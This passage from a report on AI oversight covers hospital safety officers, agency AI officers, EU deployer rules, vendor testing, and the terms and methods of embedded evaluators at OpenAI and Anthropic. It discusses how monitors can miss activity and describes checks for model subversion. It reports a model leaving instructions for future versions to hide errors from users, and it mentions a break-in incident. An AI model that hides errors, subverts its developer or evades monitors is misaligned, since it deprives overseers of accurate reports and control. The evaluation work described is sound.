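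English hospitals have the most clearly defined post. Each must name a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with knowledge of risk management. The requirement comes from DCB0160, an NHS standard for managing clinical risk when an organisation deploys and uses health IT. NHS England's 2025 guidance applies the standard to ambient scribes, generative AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note.

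The officer's main tools are a hazard log and a safety case. Suppose a hospital wants to introduce an AI scribe. One hazard is that its draft note omits a drug allergy, and a doctor later prescribes the drug. The officer and her colleagues record in the log how this could happen, how badly it could hurt a patient and how likely it is. They then add controls, such as requiring the doctor to enter allergies in a separate field, and estimate the risk again. The safety case explains whether the remaining risk is acceptable and why.

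DCB0160 makes top management responsible for providing resources and competent staff, but hospitals have some choice over where to place the clinical safety officer. An officer in the digital department is closer to the technical work but less independent than one under the medical director. Developers face the same trade-off when placing their testers.

Manufacturers must produce their own safety case under a companion standard, DCB0129, so the officer gets more documentation than most customers do. But a company selling a scribe may have built it on another company's frontier model. It can document its own product thoroughly and still know little about how the developer trained the model.

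American hospitals have no equivalent national post. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, the largest US hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance on the responsible use of AI. The guidance recommends a formal governance structure, risk and bias assessments, ongoing quality checks, and confidential reporting of safety events. It is voluntary, and each hospital decides who does the work.

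*Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals*, by Nong and colleagues (2025), is the best-known survey of local testing. It analyses answers from 2,425 hospitals to a 2023 survey. About 65 per cent used AI or predictive models. Of those, 61 per cent had checked a model's accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44 per cent had checked for bias. Hospitals were more likely to test if they had healthier finances or had built their own models, so those that relied most on vendors' claims tended to be least likely to check them.

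A federal brief on the 2024 survey gave higher figures, with roughly four in five hospitals that use predictive AI reporting some evaluation of accuracy. The increase may not be progress, because both surveys rely on hospitals' own answers, and a hospital can truthfully report an evaluation if one analyst spent an afternoon checking one model.

A serious local test can show that a tool performs worse than its supplier reports. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a sepsis warning tool from Epic, a big supplier of patient-record software, on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. The tool scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance at ranking patients by risk and 1 is perfect. Epic's own documents gave 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold the researchers studied, the tool missed 67 per cent of the patients who had sepsis, while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all stays.

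The surveys and the sepsis study cover older predictive tools, so they don't measure how hospitals test frontier models. A hospital can score a sepsis prediction later by checking whether the patient developed sepsis. But a generated clinical note can be wrong in dozens of ways, and somebody has to listen to the consultation again to find the errors. Hospitals that struggled to test predictive tools will probably find it harder to test tools that generate notes.

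### Government agencies

In US federal agencies, chief AI officers are responsible for this work. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set out their job in an April 2025 memorandum, summarised in *Memo 25-21* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies. Agencies had 60 days to appoint an officer, and the larger ones had 90 days to convene a governance board, according to Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy*. OODA Loop's *White House Orders Federal Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption* adds that someone at deputy secretary level chairs the board, so AI risk comes to the attention of one of the agency's most senior officials.

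The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, defined as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on rights or safety (quoted in Akin Gump, *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*). This would include a system that recommends cutting someone's disability payments, but not normally one that summarises meetings. Agencies must test high-impact AI before deployment, complete an impact assessment and monitor for harm afterwards (ML Strategies, 2025). They also need an independent review and human oversight.

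Under the memorandum, a chief AI officer can waive one or more of these practices if compliance would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. According to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, a legal briefing, the agency must publish the waiver, and without one it must safely stop using a system that does not comply. The officer also tracks waivers and reports them to OMB.

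The same officer is also supposed to promote AI. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes a White House fact sheet that describes chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy". An officer whose success depends on adoption may find it easy to believe that a test is impeding critical operations. Publication and the report to OMB offer some protection because the officer has to defend the waiver to people outside the agency, but they do little for a citizen whose claim the system has already rejected. The Biden administration's 2024 memorandum also allowed waivers, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

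The memorandum also covers models bought from vendors. An agency without access to the code, model or data can query the service and study its answers, or give the vendor test data and ask for the results. The agency learns more by querying the service itself, because a vendor that runs the test also learns what is in it. A companion memorandum on purchasing requires contracts to let agencies regularly monitor and evaluate a system's performance and risks, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*.

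There is much less evidence about what the officers do. Agencies publish annual inventories of their AI uses, which help outsiders find the high-impact ones but don't show whether anyone tested them well. MeriTalk's 2025 study drew on just 10 chief AI officers. The memorandum exempts national security systems, so it would not settle the questions about OpenAI's staff at the Department of War.

### The EU's rules for deployers

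The EU's AI Act applies to all three sectors and comes closest to making the overseer's post a legal requirement. It imposes duties on "deployers" (organisations that use AI systems) when those systems are "high-risk". High-risk systems include those that assess a person's creditworthiness, decide eligibility for public benefits or triage emergency patients, as well as AI in many medical devices.

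Under Article 26, deployers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following their existing governance rules.

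The Act doesn't specify a rank or a reporting line, and "authority" could mean different things. A nurse may have the authority to ignore one recommendation from a triage system but not to switch the system off when it is clearly failing. A hospital that wants to honour the purpose of Article 26 would give somebody on each shift the authority to switch it off.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. Amendments that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Organisations therefore have longer to train overseers, and there is no record yet of how regulators enforce the article.

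Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, an organisation that puts a developer's general-purpose system to a high-risk use can itself become the legal provider. A bank that uses a general chatbot to score loan applicants might then have to meet a provider's duties on technical documentation and risk management without having the developer's knowledge of the model.

### What the customer cannot see

An assessor at a customer organisation can study a model's outputs, the logs that she and the vendor keep, and whatever the developer publishes. She normally can't inspect the training data or the developer's unpublished test results. If the developer knows that the model handles certain medical abbreviations badly but hasn't published this, a hospital's assessor may have to rediscover it from the hospital's patient records.

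In their April guidance, US banking agencies accept that a vendor may withhold code, data and methods, but they still expect a bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance. A bank can meet that expectation for a credit score with 20 inputs but not, in the same sense, for a frontier model, so the validator has to rely far more on how the system behaves.

Published test results only partly fill the gap, because a model's behaviour can vary with its set-up as much as it did for OpenAI's agents. A hospital's assistant has its own instructions, document store and doctors, and the developer has not tested them together.

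Surveys suggest that the gap was wide even before the recent growth of generative AI. In a 2024 survey of 118 British financial firms, nearly half of AI users had only a "partial understanding" of the technology they used, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. The survey attributed this partly to systems bought from outside suppliers.

A bank may also use a frontier model without knowing it, for example by buying loan-processing software whose vendor sends customer data to a model from a company the bank has no contract with. As Greenberg Traurig explain, the bank is still accountable to its regulator if that model fails.

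The developer may change even a well-understood system by replacing the model, adjusting a safety filter or rewriting a product's hidden instructions. An approval from March may therefore not apply to the system in use in June. Members of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium (2026), a group convened by the Bank of England and the FCA, pointed out that one application often contains several models, each of which can change independently. They favoured testing both the individual parts and the whole system, with more emphasis on outcomes.

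### Working around the gap

The most useful thing a customer can build is a **local test set**, a collection of its own cases with answers its experts have agreed on. For a hospital's AI scribe, this might be 300 recorded consultations, used with consent, including strong accents, interruptions and patients who correct themselves. The hospital should keep the set away from the vendor, or the vendor may tune the product to it.

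If the scribe omits no allergies in 300 cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent. (The usual 95 per cent limit is the rate *p* at which 300 successes in a row would have a 5 per cent chance, so (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 and *p* ≈ 0.01.) At that rate, a hospital that writes 2,000 notes a week would have about 20 omissions a week. The officer therefore still needs the separate allergy field, and a larger test for the hazards that could kill someone.

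A customer can limit unexpected changes through **version pinning**, which means requesting a particular dated version from the developer's API instead of the latest one. This keeps last month's test results relevant to this month's system, but it may not freeze the filters and other software around the model, and off-the-shelf products often don't offer it. Developers also retire old versions, so pinning only gives the customer time to test the replacement. Staying on an old version for too long is risky if the new one fixes a security flaw.

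**Retesting** works best when staff run the same cases through the old and new versions of the model. Suppose the new version fails 12 cases that the old one passed, and passes 3 that the old one failed. If the two were equally good, each of these 15 cases would be equally likely to favour either version, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4 per cent of the time. That is enough reason to hold the upgrade and read the 12 failures. Comparing only total scores could miss a problem, because a version that fixes six trivial errors and introduces six dangerous ones scores the same as before. Staff should also run each case more than once, because these models can answer the same question differently each time.

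Steptoe says that one-off validation may not be enough for systems whose behaviour changes with updates, prompts or third-party modifications. A new prompt, data source or permission should therefore trigger a retest. A small set of test cases run automatically every night could also catch a change that the vendor failed to mention.

Contracts can fill in some of what testing can't. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* suggests an AI-specific addendum for banks, and British firms are negotiating over much the same points. For an embedded assessor, the most valuable terms would be these:

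- notice of material changes, early enough to retest before they go live;
- prompt reports of incidents, including failures at other customers that could recur here;
- audit rights, and cooperation when the customer investigates a failure;
- the names of any other AI providers behind the product.

Incident data deserve more attention than they get. If an AI scribe has omitted allergies from notes at five hospitals, the vendor may be the only party that knows there is a pattern. The FCA plans to extend its major-incident reporting rules to cover significant AI failures and near-misses, according to Legal 500. That would help the regulator see patterns, but a validator at an individual bank would benefit only if the regulator or the vendor passed the information on.

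Small customers may not get these terms. In the 2026 British survey, the three largest suppliers of model APIs accounted for 54 per cent of reported relationships, and a district hospital has little leverage over companies of that size. Customers also cannot easily threaten to leave, since only a minority of the surveyed firms had tested their exit plans. US agencies faced this problem when the president told them to stop using Anthropic's tools. A tested fallback is very useful to an assessor with few contractual rights, because she can recommend switching a model off knowing that the hospital can still write its notes.

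## Agreeing what embedded staff may see

A hospital's assessor usually cannot inspect a vendor's training data. An embedded evaluator works alongside the people who hold that data, so what she sees depends largely on the terms of her visit. An employee's access depends mostly on her job and her manager, but an outsider needs an agreement, and evaluators and developers argued over the terms of these agreements throughout autumn 2026.

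### Infrastructure, people and documents

Charnock and colleagues divide an evaluator's sources into personnel, documentation and infrastructure (models, sandboxes, training environments and monitors). They count agent logs as documentation, but an evaluator who can search the live logs will learn more than one who receives a selection.

Suppose a developer's policy requires staff to review every serious flag from a monitor within 24 hours, and a quarterly report gives the average review time as nine hours. An evaluator who has only these documents would probably approve the process. But an embedded evaluator with access to the monitoring system finds flags from a Saturday that nobody opened until Monday evening. Over lunch, an engineer tells her that the weekend rota lapsed when two people changed teams, and that the quarterly average covers only weekdays.

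Access to **infrastructure** lets an evaluator test a developer's claims instead of trusting them. She can have an agent do something forbidden and see whether the monitor flags it. She can also compare checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training, to find out when a bad behaviour first appeared. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

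The investigation of that break-in shows what evaluators lose without this access. According to Charnock and colleagues, the METR and Redwood Research team could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The team worked from transcripts and had to ask OpenAI how it had put the datasets together, then request a fuller set. Because they couldn't query the model, they couldn't rerun it with one detail changed to see whether it behaved differently.

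They were also short of time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice. The team had so much material that it delegated much of the reading to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that the agents' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". A right to see the logs is much less useful without the software and the weeks needed to read them.

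Infrastructure is the most dangerous thing for a host to share. An attacker who stole an evaluator's credentials might copy the model's weights (the numbers learned in training, which are in effect the model), remove its safety controls or insert a backdoor. Sharing infrastructure also requires engineers to set up accounts and permissions, and someone to pay for the computing.

**People** know things nobody has written down, such as why a team set an alarm threshold where it did and which alarm everyone ignores. They can also tell an evaluator which system to look at, which is hard to work out from a file list. Charnock and colleagues point out that employees may tell on-site reviewers more in casual conversation than through formal channels, including concerns they have not raised with management. Hearing such things is much of the value of an embedded post and a good part of why companies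 are nervous about it.

Internal message channels such as Slack preserve what staff said before an incident gave them a reason to choose their words carefully. But they also contain customers' names, legal advice and plans for unrelated products, which a company can't easily remove. Interviews take up the time of the engineers who are hardest to spare. An engineer may also misremember a date or hold a grudge, so an evaluator should treat anything said in a message or an interview as a lead and look for confirmation in a log or a document.

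**Documents** are the best evidence of what the company knew and decided. An incident report can establish that managers heard about a fault in March, and a decision record can show who accepted the risk of not fixing it. Handing documents over takes little work beyond removing unrelated secrets, but the company will sometimes have written them with an audience in mind.

The amount of information reviewers get varies greatly, even at one company. For a review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR received existing internal materials and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. A year later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used only the company's internal report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had engaged them before it announced its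 new access terms.

Sharing documents with an evaluator also carries a legal risk, because the documents may later have to be disclosed in court. Charnock and colleagues cite Capital One, an American bank that a federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's forensic report on a data breach.

### The September pledges

The "employee-like access" that Amodei and Altman promised in September is ambiguous, because employees of an AI company don't all have the same access. For example, a recruiter can't open the training code, and the engineer who wrote it may never see an incident report.

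Charnock and colleagues use a more exact standard, a comparison with employees who do similar work. They add that the developer should give an evaluator anything else she asks for unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should tell her. This default probably matters more than any list of permitted systems, because an evaluator can't list a dashboard she doesn't know exists.

### Anthropic's three tiers

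In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to them, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows this information to evaluators, who publish evidence and conclusions.

How much evaluators see at Anthropic depends on their tier, according to Reuters. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, and Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access after the current review. Middle-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Top-tier evaluators also get employee-like access, and METR is the only one in that tier so far.

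METR's arrangement comes close to the standard that Charnock and colleagues set. Two of its three exclusions, customer data and legally privileged material, seem easy to defend, provided the company doesn't copy lawyers into awkward emails just to make them privileged.

Excluding model architecture is more troublesome. Suppose a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in internal numbers and less in written text. A monitor that reads the text would catch less, and an evaluator who didn't know about the design might trust the monitor too much. One of Reuters' sources described this as a general sticking point, since information that a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. How much the exclusion hinders METR depends partly on whether Anthropic's own risk assessors know the architecture, which Anthropic has not made clear.

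These terms came out of a negotiation. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and let evaluators disclose the limits on their access.

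### OpenAI's four pilots

According to its announcement, quoted by ITPro, OpenAI gives its assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These include checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, but each assessor gets a different selection.

Apollo Research can examine relevant code and datasets at OpenAI, query intermediate checkpoints, and study records of reinforcement learning, including the rewards and the model's written reasoning. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. According to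 Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, Apollo must send any follow-up about confidential matters through OpenAI.

**METR** can sample checkpoints, monitoring records and rollouts (records of the model's attempts at tasks) from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This subject is narrow, but within the agreed limits METR has more freedom to decide what to look for and how. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The two have also agreed in principle on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors but have not settled its scope.

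**Transluce** gives the clearest account of terms of any of the four, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). They can also review selected alignment tests, many transcripts and safety case documents, and run some of their own tools on the models. They can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

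**Goodfire** has what it calls "deep access" to OpenAI's internal models and systems, and Mother Jones complained that nobody had explained what this meant.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Pledged as ongoing | Four months | First phase covers one training run | Six weeks; about eight more intended for early 2027 |
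| Models and systems | Roughly what risk assessment teams see, without model architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, code and training data | Checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models and selected alignment tests |
| Message channels | Internal tools roughly matching those of risk staff | No Slack | No Slack | No Slack |
| Interviewees | Anthropic encourages staff to share as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | Staff whom OpenAI approves; METR can request others | Staff whom OpenAI approves; Transluce can request others |
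| Scope | METR assesses risks, incidents and practices | Both sides agree on claims, models and periods | Both sides agree on the run; METR sets priorities within it | Both sides agree on the tests; OpenAI rules on further requests |

Limits on which periods Apollo may examine could affect its results more than they seem to, particularly on the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Suppose OpenAI holds 12 months of records, models made such attempts in three of those months, and Apollo examines two months picked at random. Apollo would have about a 55 per cent chance (9/12 × 8/11) of missing all three. If OpenAI proposes the months, the chance could be higher even without bad faith, because quiet months tend to have tidier records. Finding no attempts would therefore support a claim about those two months much more strongly than a claim about the whole year.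 Letting Apollo choose the dates would help, with no obvious harm to security.

The rule on interviews creates a similar difficulty. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms Zvi quotes. It is reasonable not to publish unconfirmed remarks as fact, but if the log that would confirm a remark lies outside the agreed period, Apollo can't verify it independently, and OpenAI decides whether it can be published. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI declined to attest.

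In September Apollo argued that meaningful outside testing required access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later it accepted much less, in an agreement it called *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It treated the right to explain the agreement's limits publicly as essential. The two positions are compatible if the pilot leads to wider access.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

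Other developers have shared internal material with outside evaluators, though the known examples are more limited than METR's placement at Anthropic. For a pilot study in early 2026, Google and Meta let METR read their internal models' chains of thought and review non-public evidence about the control of agents. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to METR's summary, reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. xAI has also given METR access and tokens.

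Charnock and colleagues note that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have also signalled general support for embedded assessments, but this doesn't commit either company to particular terms. Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House accord, which promises independent assessment. That could mean anything from a review of documents to assessors based permanently at the company.

### Do the pilots fall short?

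OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during outside safety work. All three objected to the pilots. They regarded the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise and thought the structure made it easy for the company to hide what it wanted. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

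The dismissed researchers know how the company works, and they were closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in. They may also resent their former employer, but their main point doesn't depend on their testimony, because Transluce itself wrote that its access was "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access.

Critics focused on access to people. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said free conversations "help you find your blind spots." She is quoted in Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, a weak source that relays reporting by the American broadcaster NPR. Under OpenAI's rules, an assessor must involve management before having a substantive conversation with anyone who is not on the approved list. An employee worried about her manager's project might well prefer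 not to talk to an assessor under those conditions.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argued that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give the company the final say over much of what assessors examine. That standard is hard for any voluntary arrangement to meet. Anthropic also chose its evaluators and decided what to exclude.

In its announcement, which Zvi quotes, OpenAI said it had consulted the assessors on its procedures and was trying to combine deep access with security, confidentiality and independence. It added that norms for this kind of work "have yet to be standardized". A spokesperson told NPR that the company expected to deepen the relationships over time.

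The critics are right that these pilots don't deliver what Altman promised. The absence of an industry standard is a weak excuse, because Anthropic had published terms a month earlier and METR had published a proposal. But falling short of the promise doesn't make the pilots poor research. METR is free to search a company's largest training run for problems that the company's tests missed, which could reveal more than a year of loosely defined "employee-like" access would. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who called METR's part "extremely narrow", still thought the collaborations were reasonable, and good if treated as a first step.

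It should become clearer in 2027 whether OpenAI means them as a first step. Transluce plans a follow-up with deeper access to alignment tests and information on how the results inform release decisions. If that goes ahead and the second METR assessment is broad, the charge of a retreat will look weaker. Another round of six-week pilots on the same terms would support that charge.

### The case for limits

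Developers have legitimate secrets, and an embedded evaluator may learn some of them without asking. Charnock and colleagues distinguish explicit knowledge, such as a description of how a company develops its models, from tacit knowledge, such as how its engineers approach a security problem. A company can stop an evaluator from copying files, but it can't make her forget an idea she overheard.

The fear that secrets will reach a rival is stronger because there are so few evaluators. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so people who know the internal systems of two direct competitors may soon share an office. METR could keep the teams apart, but each would then have less expertise to draw on, since the person who found a flaw in one company's monitor is the obvious person to look for it in the other's.

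Some limits also protect the public. A detailed account of how to evade a monitor would help an attacker, and possibly a future model trained on it.

Evaluators' own security is another concern. The incidents at OpenAI's two outside testing partners involved test set-ups rather than leaked secrets, and they are a reason to run dangerous tests inside the developer's own controlled systems. Security is therefore a reason to set strict rules for evaluators on site, but only a weak reason to keep them out.

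Companies also worry about embarrassment and lawsuits if, for example, an evaluator finds that a monitor they had publicly praised missed unauthorised activity. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers will largely have to accept this risk, since evaluations are meant to find such problems. They concede that a voluntary system exposes only the companies that take part. Those companies can fairly complain that the law doesn't require others to do the same, but that would be a bad reason to hide the monitor from evaluators.

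### Safeguards

OpenAI used fairly strict precautions in the monitoring exercise of July and August. The METR and Redwood researchers had access to code, documentation and some technical staff, but they had company escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that "never left the premises", according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They still found several new vulnerabilities, so external researchers can produce useful findings under tight physical security.

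Charnock and colleagues list further measures from other industries. A developer can limit each account to what the assessment needs, log what evaluators do and revoke access quickly if something looks wrong. It can also screen material before it leaves the building and seat evaluators away from unrelated projects. In American patent cases, experts may have to read the opposing side's source code on secured computers at that side's lawyers' offices, with a log of every inspection and no copies removed. Companies planning a merger share competitive information in similarly closed "clean rooms". A developer that considers a secret too sensitive for any outsider ought to explain why these methods wouldn't protect it.

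A cooling-off period, during which a former evaluator can't work for a competitor, addresses the knowledge she takes with her when she leaves. The usual precedent is an American rule that bars certain senior bank examiners for one year from paid work for a bank they supervised. That rule guards against examiners who go easy on a future employer, whereas AI developers mainly fear that an evaluator will join a rival, so it would need rewriting. It might also be hard to enforce in California, which voids most agreements not to compete. A cooling-off period could also put off recruits, who are already scarce. As Charnock and colleagues observe, a developer's own employees may be free to go straight to a competitor, so an evaluator under a firm restriction could be the smaller risk.

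Vetting is easier to defend than its critics suggest. Transluce staff need OpenAI's approval to take part, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. States have a similar power over nuclear inspectors, since the International Atomic Energy Agency needs a state's consent to each one. Vetting becomes a problem if a company can reject someone for past criticism, so the company should have to explain any rejection to the evaluator's employer.

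Safeguards can also interfere with the work. An escort who sits in on an interview will hear what the employee says about her boss. Access logs show which files an evaluator opened and when, and a team under assessment could use them to guess what she has found. The escort can wait outside the room instead, and the logs can go to security staff who don't report to that team.

### Terms to settle before work starts

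Most of these arguments are easier to resolve before anyone has found anything. The agreement should cover at least the following:

- **The comparison.** The parties name the internal job whose access the evaluator will match, list the exclusions, and agree that she gets anything else she requests unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse.
- **Models and dates.** The evaluator chooses the periods she samples, and the agreement explains how new models come into scope.
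- **People.** She can interview staff in private and contact people off any approved list without telling their managers. Staff have a written assurance that the company won't punish them for answering.
- **Security.** The developer specifies the devices, what may leave the building, who reads the access logs and how long any cooling-off period lasts.
- **Time and tools.** She has enough computing power to do the work, can bring her own software, and can return to check a repair.
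- **Refusals.** Both sides keep one list of every request and its outcome, and the evaluator can publish a version without the secrets.

Transluce's agreement with OpenAI already includes much of the last item. Transluce will report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. If the two disagree about access, Transluce can escalate the dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

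A useful entry in the list might record that the evaluator asked for all flagged agent transcripts from January on 3 February, and that the head of security refused on 10 February because they contained customers' code. The company offered 200 transcripts with the code removed, so the evaluator could confirm that the monitor worked on those but could not estimate how often it failed. A request that goes unanswered for, say, five working days should count as refused, because in a six-week pilot a two-week wait uses up a third of the time.

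## Examining the systems from inside

Once evaluators have access to a developer's systems, they have to decide what to examine. Most safety claims are too broad to test directly. For example, "Our internal agents are well monitored" can be true of nearly every agent even if the few that could do real damage are poorly monitored. Evaluators therefore split each claim into statements that evidence could contradict, and list the evidence they need for each one. They then test the systems, compare the records with what staff tell them, and note anything they couldn't check. After the developer has fixed the faults, they test again.

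### From a broad claim to checkable statements

Apollo Research's plan at OpenAI is the clearest public example of the first step. Apollo will assess four claims about subversion (a model secretly working against its developer), which Zvi reproduces. It will do this in two stages, with one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims. The table shows how an evaluator might make each claim specific enough to check. The statements in the middle column are illustrations, not Apollo's wording.

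| Apollo's claim | A statement an evaluator could check | Evidence she would need |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | In a random sample of training tasks, the model never scores higher by hiding what it did | Training tasks, rewards, written reasoning, several checkpoints |
| Hard tests do not provoke subversion | The model behaves equally well whether or not it suspects a test | OpenAI's test results, and Apollo's own tests on the same models |
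| Models have not tried it during internal use | A search that finds planted examples finds no real ones | Transcripts of internal use, monitor flags, records of how staff resolved them |
| Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it | Monitors flag most runs in which testers have told a model to subvert its instructions | Working monitors, and the reasoning they read |

According to UA.News, OpenAI reported that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors from users. This gives Apollo a reason to look at training.

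The wording of the claim about internal use matters because a search that finds no attempts at subversion can still leave some undetected. Suppose an evaluator searches 3,000 randomly chosen internal runs and finds no attempts. She also plants 50 fake attempts, and the search finds 40 of them. By the same arithmetic as for the hospital's AI scribe, the rate of attempts her search can detect could still be as high as 0.1 per cent. Since the search misses about a fifth of attempts, the limit for all real attempts is about 0.125 per cent. At a developer with a million runs a month, that would allow up to 1,250 attempts a month. "We found no attempts" would be true, but readers also need to know the limit. OpenAI makes a related point in advising outside testers that the most useful reports specify the claim a test set-up was meant to support.

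A list of claims can only cover failures that somebody has thought of. METR's search of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run is more open-ended, because METR sets its own priorities. Transluce will assess OpenAI's tests. Goodfire's researchers have no particular claim to verify and will help OpenAI's staff find and correct unwanted behaviour.

### Testing, comparing and retesting

Two three-week monitoring exercises are small examples of direct testing. METR sent one person to Anthropic in March 2026, and one researcher each from METR and Redwood worked at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each exercise revealed several weaknesses that the company had not known about.

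An exercise of this kind can prove that weaknesses exist, but it gives little idea of how many remain. Testers can make a rough estimate with a method ecologists use to count fish. Two testers work separately and then compare lists. If one finds eight flaws, the other finds six, and four appear on both lists, the estimated total is 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12, of which the testers have found ten. If only one flaw appears on both lists, the estimate is 48, of which they have found 13. The estimate is usually too low, because both testers tend to find the obvious flaws and miss the obscure ones, but it would still be more useful to a developer than a list alone.

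Live testing can set off false alarms or disrupt real work. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers tag an evaluator's traffic so that staff can filter out the alerts it triggers. That works for testing whether a monitor raises a flag. But to test whether a tired reviewer opens and understands the flag, the evaluator has to hide the tag from the reviewer and have a senior manager ready to step in.

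Evaluators can check records against what staff tell them, and vice versa. A report may list a high catch rate for a monitor when the transcripts show that the developer tested it only with weak attacks. An engineer may describe a check that the team has since abandoned. Charnock and colleagues also warn that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluator can't see. A sensible evaluator asks two people separately how a process works before opening the log, and watches the process run if their accounts differ.

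Some of what the evaluator is told will have no log to support it. If the company formally attests to such a claim, as Apollo's agreement with OpenAI allows, it commits itself to an answer, but the evaluator should still label the claim as the company's own account.

Her notes should also show whether she looked and found nothing, ran out of time, or lacked the access she needed. Readers easily mistake the last two for the first. Apollo says its reports will include the questions it couldn't assess.

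Retesting fixes is the step that evaluators most easily lose when their visit has a fixed end date. According to Channel NewsAsia, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this when they published. They had also assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was expanding it. A proper retest repeats the original attack and tries variations, because a hurried fix may block only the exact case in the report. It also checks that the fix hasn't produced so many false alarms that reviewers stop reading them.

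### What to examine first

Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators cover at least three subjects: how developers monitor their agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether models stay aligned through training and use. They chose these because all three are central to the risks of internal use, look feasible to assess soon, and are hard to judge from outside.

**Monitoring** has to cover the riskiest activity. Running the strongest monitor on everything is expensive, so developers tend to use cheaper monitors widely and save the strong ones for risky work. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1 per cent of its internal agent traffic went unmonitored, but the monitors that read a model's reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The percentage was a poor guide to risk because it counted harmless and dangerous traffic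 equally. A good result would be a full inventory of agent activity, with strong monitors on every agent that can reach model weights, training systems or the monitors themselves. It would be a bad result to find even a small category of agents that nobody had known was exempt.

A monitor's accuracy depends on both missed cases and false alarms, since it could catch every case by flagging everything. In METR tests that Charnock and colleagues cite, giving monitors access to an agent's reasoning raised the average catch rate from 52 to 80 per cent. These monitors would therefore become much less useful if models learned to hide their reasoning.

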